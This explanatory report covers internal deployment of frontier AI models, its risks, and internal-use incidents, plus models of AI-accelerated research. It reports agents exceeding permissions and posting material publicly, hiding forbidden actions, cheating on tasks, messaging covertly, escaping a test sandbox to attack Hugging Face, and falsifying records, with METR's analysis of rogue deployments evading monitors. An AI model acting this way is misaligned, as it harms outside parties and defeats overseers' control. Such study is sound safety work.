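# Risks from AI models used inside the companies that build them, and what model cards at release can show

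## What is internal deployment, and what happens before a model is released?

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, while nobody outside can use it. Most people first encounter a model when it appears in a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, which is also when most public information about it is published. By then, the company's staff have typically had it for weeks or months. They have written software with it, tested it for flaws, and often used it in research for the next model.

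The models discussed here are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written for policymakers, uses "general-purpose" to describe software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can afford to.

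Many frontier models now work as AI agents. An agent receives a goal, plans, and carries out a long series of steps with little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Agents use tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a programmer's command line. Inside a company, those tools can include the company's own computers, which is much of the reason people worry about internal deployment.

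The usual definition of internal deployment comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, which defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Read literally, this means internal deployment ends if the company lends the model to a single outside partner, even though staff go on using it exactly as before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects on roughly this ground and instead counts any model the developer uses for "privileged tasks": AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, or maintaining core infrastructure. This includes public models that the company also uses for its own research, and excludes a secret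 model used only to draft memos. Apollo's definition is more convenient for asking what happens before release, because it stops applying at release. But the objection is a good one, since staff use still carries risks after release.

A company can release a model outside the company in two ways. It can give the model to a few chosen organisations, known as limited partner access, or release it to the public through an app, a paid connection for programmers, or downloadable files. Public release usually comes with a model card, a document in which the developer describes the model's capabilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its version a system card. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from help with biological weapons to scores on coding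 tests.

### A model's life, in order

Developers do not all follow the same sequence, and the stages overlap. Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which described its process at unusual length in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. Other companies' processes may differ.

The developer first pre-trains the model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Many of these tasks take place in practice environments with real tools, so a model may already be taking actions, to a limited extent,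 before anyone has deployed it.

At this stage the model is used mostly by the people training it. It may not yet have learned to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring can lag behind training. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on pre-release models for several weeks. During the pause it built a classifier, a program that flags suspect behaviour, and installed it in those environments, which had evidently been running without it. Outsiders generally know nothing about this, and may not know that the training run exists. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies regard even the existence of a training run as commercially sensitive.

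During training, the developer saves and tests intermediate copies of the model, known as checkpoints or snapshots. It also makes variants, most importantly a "helpful-only" model that complies with whatever the user asks, including harmful requests. Researchers need it to find out what the model could do if it never refused. Stix and colleagues note that experimenting with base and helpful-only models is ordinary industry practice, and that any internal tool built on one would give its users abilities they couldn't get from the public version. Outsiders learn about these copies late, and only through brief mentions. In its model cards, Anthropic reports test results from the final snapshots unless it says otherwise.

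Then staff begin to use the model for real work. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic allowed this as soon as it judged a snapshot ready, based on tests run during training, and the snapshot could go straight into the company's agentic coding tools. For Mythos Preview, whose progress in training had somewhat alarmed the company, Anthropic added a 24-hour gate. It kept the model out of agentic tools and limited it to a small testing group while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company to see how the model responded, and security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The testers found no sign of coherent hostile goals, but the snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to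 have finished steps it had made up. They recommended going ahead, and research leadership reviewed the findings before lifting the restrictions.

Anthropic later concluded that the most concerning behaviours it saw in Mythos Preview appeared only in the monitored internal use that followed the 24-hour test. The worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes a great many transcripts, and a small test group cannot produce the variety of tasks that a whole company does. The short window also pushed testers towards the most blatant failures. Internal use is therefore partly a test, which complicates any simple rule of testing a model before using it, and it exposes the company to the behaviours it is testing for.

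Next, the company widens internal access to the model, which can range from select teams or executives to the entire company. Other AI systems may also be among the users, according to Apollo Research's summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). At this point, an agent may have permission to read and change the company's code and start jobs on its computers. In 2025, Stix and colleagues suspected that safeguards would often be weaker for internal use than for public use. Safeguards tend to reduce a model's capabilities somewhat, and internal use puts a company's reputation and customer base at less risk than a public launch does. They said they were speculating, since there was no public evidence either way.

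There is now some evidence about how AI companies monitor internal use of their models, and it is mixed. Anthropic runs automated monitoring over its internal traffic and published what it caught Fable 5.1 doing there, including rare cases of working around restrictions to finish a task. But Anthropic's account of its security work described extending this monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, so coverage had previously been narrower. The company was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

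Before a model is released, outsiders depend on leaks, hints and whatever the company chooses to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of public knowledge about how advanced models are developed, tested and deployed as a gap in the evidence, and says the gap is worst for internally deployed systems.

Formal safety testing begins on early snapshots of the model and becomes more intensive as release approaches. Anthropic runs most of the tests itself, but it also gives versions of the model to outside testers, including government organisations, before the public knows the model exists. Some of these versions have had the training that discourages harmful answers, and others have not.

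A company may next give the model to selected partners. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic decided to give it to a small number of partners for defensive work instead of selling it generally. Anthropic still published a system card, its first for a model without a general release. Partners may get a less restricted version than the public does. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as the public Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and it is available only to vetted users.

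At public release, the developer adds the last safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests in those two fields, and publishes the model card. Anyone can then test the model and compare its behaviour with the developer's description.

Some models may never be released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on one that Anthropic had disclosed in a risk report that August. Staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions" it does not intend to release. Because model cards accompany releases, a model like this may never have one.

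### What staff do with the models

Much internal use is the same as in any office with an AI subscription, such as summarising documents, drafting messages and thinking through plans. An error in this work might waste an afternoon. Errors in code are more serious because software stays in use and other software comes to depend on it, though a mistake in an internal dashboard still has limited effects.

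Internal deployment also affects safety testing, because developers now use models to check other models. To review how Mythos Preview had behaved in training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarise them and rate how worrying each one was. For the September 2026 system card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of its internal chat channels and asked whether the draft section on the newer model's alignment was fair. The reply was mostly favourable, with some reservations about what the draft left out. People also read samples of the transcripts and reviewed the results, but if the checking model is unreliable, the company's assessment of its next model will be less accurate, perhaps without anyone noticing.

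The stakes are highest when a company uses a model for AI research. The model may write the code that trains its successor, produce the data the successor learns from, or run the experiments that decide what to try next. A fault it introduces can therefore persist after the model itself is replaced. There is no clear line between this work and ordinary coding, since the same engineer may ask the same agent to fix a web page and then the training software. That is one reason Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which tasks their internal models do, how long they run without human steering, and how much of their work on training software a human expert reviews.

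### Why companies use models internally first

The simplest reason to deploy a model internally before release is that a company cannot responsibly release a model it does not understand, and using the model is one of the better ways to understand it. Staff who used Mythos Preview reported that it wrote in dense jargon, referred to requests nobody had made, and continued with tasks when it should have stopped and waited for a person. The first two problems had largely improved by the final version. The third was still the clearest theme in the feedback, but Anthropic could at least tell its partners about it. It is surely better to discover such problems while employees use the model on systems the company can monitor than after millions of customers have started using it.

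Holding a model back can also give a company time to build protections. Stix and colleagues cite Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI kept inside the company for more than a year. They commend OpenAI for using the early prototype to do safety research and work out what safeguards the product would need. GPT-4 was available internally for six months before its release in 2023.

The other reasons are commercial. Researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour at an AI company, so a model that can do part of their work may be worth more inside the company than it would earn from customers. Keeping the best model internal also prevents rivals from using it or knowing clearly how far ahead the company is. Stix and colleagues expect these incentives to strengthen until some companies cut back on releases. At least one company, Safe Superintelligence, has said its only product will be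 a safe superintelligence, which implies that every earlier model will stay internal. The prediction has come true only in part. Anthropic kept Model 2 internal, but it released Fable 5.1 to the general public a few weeks after that news.

Testing a model internally mostly requires only a limited period of restricted access and close monitoring. But a company that wants the model to speed up its research has reason to give it to as many teams as possible, with broad permissions, for as long as it stays useful. An outsider who hears only that a model is "in internal use" cannot tell whether it is being used for testing, for research or, as is often the case, for both.

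Two disputable claims follow from this order of events. The first is that serious risk can arise before release, because capable agents may be working on sensitive systems while some safeguards are unfinished and nobody outside the company can object. The second is that reports tied to release can miss this risk, because they may arrive after it has arisen or describe a different model from the one that matters most inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies and regulators by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, accepts both claims and cites Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Whether six weeks is long enough to matter depends on what a model can do in that time and how much better it is than anything the public already has.

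## What harm can a model do before release, and what has happened so far?

AI companies' early safety policies concentrated testing just before public release, much as carmakers crash-test their cars and drug companies run clinical trials before selling anything. Testing before sale makes sense when a product mainly endangers the people who buy it, because a faulty prototype that never leaves the workshop cannot hurt many people. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, is an early argument against this approach for AI. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had done this kind of pre-release testing itself, so the essay was partly a criticism of METR's own past work.

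A company can put the public at risk just by possessing a powerful model or using it only among its own staff. Economists call harms to people who had no part in a decision externalities. METR described three ways this might happen: someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could act as an agent in pursuit of goals nobody intended. METR compared AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and with developers of nuclear technology, which must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work.

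That comparison made METR's case seem better supported than it was. People know from experience what a pathogen can do if it escapes, but METR cited no incident involving an unreleased model and wrote mostly about what could happen. Incidents in 2026 have since provided a good deal of evidence about agents, but there is still little evidence about theft and insider misuse.

METR considered testing models before release probably necessary. Such tests can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by members of the public. But METR objected to treating a model as safe because nobody has released it yet.

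### Theft of the model

A model's weights are computer files. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's monitoring or filters. Testing just before release does little to address this risk, because the tests examine how the model responds to requests, and a thief can copy the weights without using the model. A model could pass every test even if its weights had been stolen a month earlier.

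METR also pointed out that training is much harder to undo than deployment. If a company withdraws a model from the public, or stops its staff from using it, the risks from that use end. But the risk of theft begins as soon as the weights exist and lasts as long as the company keeps them, even if nobody uses the model. Deciding not to release a model therefore doesn't protect it from theft. Withholding Mythos Preview from general sale kept its hacking abilities away from most would-be attackers, but Anthropic still had to guard weights that had become very attractive to steal.

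Stix and colleagues name foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves, though they leave theft outside their main analysis.

Companies have one decent argument for saying little about unreleased models. METR conceded that secrecy gives a model some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after it if they don't know it exists or what it can do. This probably works better against opportunists than against intelligence agencies, which can assume that every leading company has something unreleased. METR answered that a company could publish its rules for handling dangerous models without announcing each new capability, much as security researchers withhold the details of a software flaw until it is fixed.

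### Misuse by insiders

Employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and they may have had it for weeks before pre-release testing begins. The tests may also cover a different version from the one employees use. Much of the work before release goes into refusals and filters for the public product, but some staff can use helpful-only copies that have neither.

Stix and colleagues add that staff may be able to write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. An employee could use it to instruct a model used across the company to favour that employee's own interests. The researchers cite a mild example from 2025, when the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemed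 to confirm the press reports. Outsiders had a chance of noticing because Grok 3 was a public product, but only colleagues could notice such an instruction in an internal model.

METR's broader complaint was that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. Just knowing that a capability exists can help people defend themselves. For example, if people know that a company's unrestricted image model can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene, they can be suspicious of images, which makes it harder for anyone with access to the model to fool them.

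Stix and colleagues describe the most extreme version of this worry, in which a company, or a few people inside it, could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. In their scenario, the company uses its models to build better models and pulls far ahead of everyone else. If the gains come from better software, the company needs no new data centres or power supplies, which are the signs outsiders usually watch for. It can copy its AI workers at will and run them without breaks, so it can outcompete human firms in almost any industry. Regulators move too slowly to respond, and human workers lose their leverage because the company needs very few of them.

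In this scenario, power might then shift without anyone planning it, as governments come to depend on the company's models for strategic work, or deliberately, through a coup. Coups have traditionally needed many people to cooperate, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the newest model, who might need very little help from anyone else. They might start with harmless projects and gradually begin using the model for their own ends.

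The point about cooperation is the most persuasive. The need to recruit other people has held back would-be dictators, and a technology that removed it would matter even if the rest of the argument were wrong. But the scenario also requires models that beat the best human experts at political persuasion, military command and cyber operations, and a lead that stays hidden while it grows. Companies have not been that secretive so far. Anthropic published more than 200 pages about Mythos Preview and disclosed Model 2, though it was not selling either model to the public. Stix and colleagues present the coup as a hypothetical, and no known event comes close to it.

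If something like it did happen, release-time testing would be of almost no use. Those tests assess what the public could do with a model, while the danger here is that only a few people have it. Releasing the model might even reduce that danger, although for ordinary misuse it is usually safer to hold a dangerous model back.

### Agents that pursue goals nobody intended

The third route is misalignment, in which an AI system's goals, and therefore its behaviour, differ from what its developers wanted. Stix and colleagues write that this might happen because developers reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, or because a model that behaves well in training acts differently in situations that training did not cover. The worst case is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing to cooperate. Some researchers expect capable agents to drift towards acquiring resources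 and avoiding interference, because both help with almost any long task, but this is still a hypothesis.

METR warned that a misaligned agent inside a company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control, or win human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, too early for testing shortly before release to prevent it.

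Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the Mythos Preview system card, divides this risk into six pathways. In the first two, a model could do safety research badly on purpose, either generally or only where it matters most. In the next two, it could hide weaknesses in code for future models to exploit, or tamper with the data that trains them. In the last two, it could copy itself out of the company and operate independently, or keep running inside the company without permission. Most of the damage in the first four pathways comes later, through other models or through research that people wrongly trust. Thorough testing of the original model at release might find nothing, because the fault would by then be in the company's code, data or next model.

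Anthropic reasoned that any of this would require a model to attempt something harmful and succeed. It considers serious harm very unlikely when people closely review all of a model's work, and more likely when models carry out long technical projects with little supervision, which is how companies increasingly want to use their internal models.

A guide by Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, combines these worries in a single taxonomy. In their scheme, harm requires three risk factors to be present together, along with at least one of two threat vectors, or sources of threat, one of which is insider threat. A company can therefore in principle prevent harm by removing any one of the three factors, but removing one threat vector is not enough, because the other can still lead to harm when all three factors are present.

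### Anthropic's surprise

The first detailed evidence about agents came from Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after the 24-hour review, and published the system card on 7 April. In the card, Anthropic admitted that when it first deployed early versions internally, it was "not aware of the level of risk" they posed.

Anthropic had seen a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them involving earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every similar job that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another incident, the model posted technical material on a public website while preparing it for an employee. In one test, Anthropic had a simulated user ask the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the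 researcher in charge. The model broke out and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its success on several obscure but public web pages.

In a few even more worrying cases, the model took actions it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. That rate is very low, but a company that uses a model for much of its work can reach 100,000 interactions quickly.

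Anthropic had looked for problems beforehand but did not foresee these incidents. It had seen loosely similar behaviour in training, but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. Its automated tests were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred. The tests of the model's inclinations were also misleading in a way, because every version of Mythos Preview seemed less inclined to misbehave than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom and less supervision than earlier models because it was more reliable.

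After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim. It judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. The *Alignment Risk Update* rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors were dangerous at Mythos Preview's level of ability, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

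All of these are Anthropic's judgements about its own product. Anthropic had little to gain from the admissions, so they are easier to believe than the reassurances. They also somewhat weaken the case for METR's recommendation that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Anthropic's 24-hour review was a step of that kind, and it missed the worst behaviour.

### METR's assessment of four companies

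METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the same kind of risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, when Anthropic's staff were getting used to Mythos Preview. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR assessed each company as a whole, on a schedule that did not depend on model releases.

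METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very robust against efforts to find it and shut it down.

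An agent that runs short of computing power has a reason to take more than its share, even if it has no grudge against its developer and no plan for the future. Agents usually work with a limited supply, and training rewards them for appearing to succeed. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a plain-language account by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes on AI risk. On one difficult programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

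As for means, the best models could complete almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could probably get about as much computing power as the employee it worked for, set up machines to run other agents, and escape casual notice. As part of the work, David Rein, a red-teamer (someone who plays the attacker to find weaknesses), spent three weeks inside Anthropic. He found weaknesses in its monitoring, which the company has been fixing.

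Staying hidden was much harder. A rogue agent would have to do many things right in succession, and one careless mistake could expose it. If anyone investigated, all the records it had left would have to be consistent. The agents METR tested made obvious mistakes and gave incoherent excuses. When METR asked the best Anthropic models to tell effective plans from ineffective ones, they did about as well as chance. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within days, or at most weeks, and could undo most of what it had done. 80,000 Hours mentions another sign of poor judgement from that period. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in four attempts.

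This was reassuring in the spring of 2026, but it depended on the agents being bad at planning, and developers were working hard to make them better at it. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the assessment the most rigorous independent assessment to date of catastrophic risk from AI development. That may well be true, but METR is judging its own work. It also acknowledged weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR flagged this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither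 solid nor central, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It needs good relations with them to continue the work.

However, the companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. The omissions probably make the companies look somewhat better than they should, so the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible seems fairly reliable. The finding that agents couldn't sustain larger ones is also more credible because it depends more on METR's own tests of the models than on what the companies chose to share. We can't infer much from either finding about models from late 2026.

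### OpenAI pauses a model

In spring or early summer 2026, an internal OpenAI model did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that a limited group of staff had been using the model under monitoring. OpenAI had designed it to work on its own for very long periods. In May, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

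The clearest example involved a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a significant improvement. It had been instructed to report the result only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's rules called for public posting. After about an hour of work, the model got past the restrictions on external access, where earlier models had given up, and posted the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and a series of record-setting entries then cited the method. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, and it credited the OpenAI model's work.

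Nobody was hurt, but a research result from an unreleased model left the company against instructions, and OpenAI could not take it back. Other results could do more harm if they got out the same way.

OpenAI used these failures to write new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When the company recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

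OpenAI presents this as a success for limited, monitored use. The claim has some merit, because no fixed set of tests can catch every problem, and a company that watches a small deployment closely can stop it when something goes wrong. But on the day OpenAI published the post, the company was discovering that its models had broken into another company's systems.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

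Hugging Face runs a widely used website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents taking the test escaped their isolated computers, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

An internal research model, similar in scale to OpenAI's public GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of it. OpenAI did not intend to release this model. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with weaker safeguards than the public version. OpenAI had not applied its usual protections to the test, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by more than a factor of 100.

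The problems had started two months earlier, in mid-May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another during training. In late May, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how significant this was. OpenAI reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the test itself, and that they advised there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity overwhelmed an internal service and shut it down. OpenAI repaired the service, added protections, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

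Within a day or so, agents were in contact again and back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests on 20 July and told the public a day later. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

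Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. Internal monitoring is only useful if the person who sees bad behaviour understands it and can stop the work, and in May and June at least one of those conditions was missing.

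Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of an unintended fault in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had got them. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack made no difference to their scores. Some agents recognised that it was outside their task and joined anyway. Others refused, and a few tried to stop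 it.

The investigation had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. According to the investigators, the window began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit therefore excluded the missed warnings in May and OpenAI's response. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they described those agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR said that any removals important to the conclusions had been acknowledged.

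Even so, the main facts come from both OpenAI and outside investigators. METR argued in 2025 that testing before release could fail to prevent harm. In this case the harm arose from a safety test itself, because measuring dangerous abilities meant giving a powerful model difficult hacking tasks with some of its protections off. Companies still need to do such tests, but they have to treat the testing as dangerous.

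OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running, so the intrusion was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense. But hundreds of agents divided up work and sustained an attack over several days, which was a stronger performance than one might have expected from the spring assessment. They were not especially good at hiding. An alert exposed them eleven days after they returned to the internet on 8 July, which fits Rein's estimate of days or weeks, although he was talking about Anthropic.

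OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which seems about right, because unreleased models can now damage organisations that have nothing to do with them. But the damage was limited, and OpenAI shut the models down once it understood what was happening. The agents started out trying to pass a test, but OpenAI found that some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The published accounts describe no long-term plot, but that is only partly reassuring, because a serious attack happened without one.

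None of these incidents involved stolen weights or an employee misusing a model. This is only weak evidence that theft and misuse are rare, because a careful thief or insider would try to avoid detection, leaving the company with nothing to report.

### Are internal models safer because their users are few and known?

For some risks, internal use is much safer than public release, because a company knows its staff and can watch what they do. Public release gives a model to millions of strangers, some of whom are criminals. A company can also withdraw a model from its own staff more easily than from paying customers, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Similarly, Anthropic says that the limited release of Mythos Preview greatly reduced the risks of misuse and manipulation.

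The number of users matters much less when the model itself causes the harm. OpenAI reports that only a small number of its staff used the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. But according to METR, the company started tests on 8 July involving tens of thousands of agents, far more than those staff could have supervised individually.

Those few users may also be able to do more with the model than any customer can, since an internal model can have access to the company's own code and computers. Stix and colleagues see a trade-off in restricting access further, because fewer people could misuse the model but fewer might notice if someone did. Having few users is the problem in the scenario where a few people seize power, since there may be almost no oversight if only the leadership can use a model.

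A company's knowledge of its users also doesn't protect people who aren't using the model. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. It learned the source of the attack a week after the intrusion, when OpenAI contacted it.

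## How could a model used for AI research speed up the models after it?

The harms described so far came directly from what a model did, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even a model that never misbehaves can affect the public indirectly, by helping its developer build stronger models sooner.

A company uses its newest model to do some of its research. This speeds up the work, so the next model is ready sooner. That model is better at research, and the company hands the work over to it. Customers play no part in these steps. This cycle can also repeat quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can put improved software back to work almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's contributors include academics and senior staff at OpenAI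 and Anthropic.

Some researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, without extra chips. Most published research is about whether this extreme outcome is possible, but a much smaller speed-up could still put a company's internal models well ahead of its public ones.

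### A simple model

Suppose we measure capability, C, in generations, so that each new model adds one. Let g be the rate at which a company would progress without AI help, and R the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster progress runs with that help. R depends on how capable the current model is, so:

dC/dt = g × R(C)

Capability grows at the base rate multiplied by the speed-up, R. If a generation of models takes 12 months without AI help, it takes 12/R months with it. That is 8 months for a speed-up of 1.5, 6 months for a speed-up of 2, and 3 months for a speed-up of 4.

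If R stayed at 2, progress would be twice as fast as before but would not keep accelerating. The feedback comes from R rising as the models improve. Suppose three successive generations would each have taken 12 months at the old pace, and R is 1.5 for the first, 2 for the second and 4 for the third. The company finishes them in 8, 6 and 3 months, a total of 17 months instead of 36.

Six weeks of internal use before release, as with Mythos Preview, matters more when a company develops new models faster. For illustration, if a generation takes a year, six weeks is about an eighth of the way to the next model, but if it takes three months, six weeks is about half of the way. A company that speeds up its research could therefore get much further ahead of the public while keeping the same gap before release.

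This model leaves out two things that slow research down. AI doesn't speed up every part of the work equally, and new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Let f be the share of research work that AI accelerates, measured by the time it used to take, and s how many times faster that work now goes. The speed-up for the whole is:

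R = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law says that the part of the work AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go overall. If AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster, that part shrinks to 6% of the original total time, while the other 40% takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 46% of the original time, so research runs about 2.2 times faster. A generation of models that took 12 months to develop would take about five and a half.

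| Share of work accelerated | Overall speed-up if that work goes 10 times faster | If it goes 100 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An engineer can therefore be right that AI has made coding ten times faster while the company as a whole is only twice as fast. The fourfold speed-up in the earlier example would require AI to accelerate at least three-quarters of the work, no matter how much faster it made that work.

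The formula is less reassuring about the future because f, the share of the work that models speed up, can rise. Companies have a strong incentive to give their models the tasks that are holding up everything else. If models make their share of the work ten times faster, raising that share from 60% to 90% more than doubles the overall speed-up. Leaving the share at 60% and making that work a hundred times faster instead adds very little.

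In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, builds a fuller model around a similar pair of quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating if a company never hired another researcher or bought another chip. Both quantities would have to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress. If it only learns to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips across more work.

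Tadepalli estimates from past trends that the share of tasks is probably growing fast enough, with a score of 3.45 where anything above 1 is enough. Efficiency scores 1.07, which is barely enough, and the uncertainty on both scores extends well below 1. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, a figure that mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, so 49% is probably too high as a forecast.

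Progress might also come in bursts. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each part uses 50 units of computing power. Making the improvable part ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it ten times more efficient again saves only another 4.5. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help most where people can check results easily, such as in making a model run faster, and less in designing a new kind of model. Some improvements also have an upper limit. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, that use can at most double.

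### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

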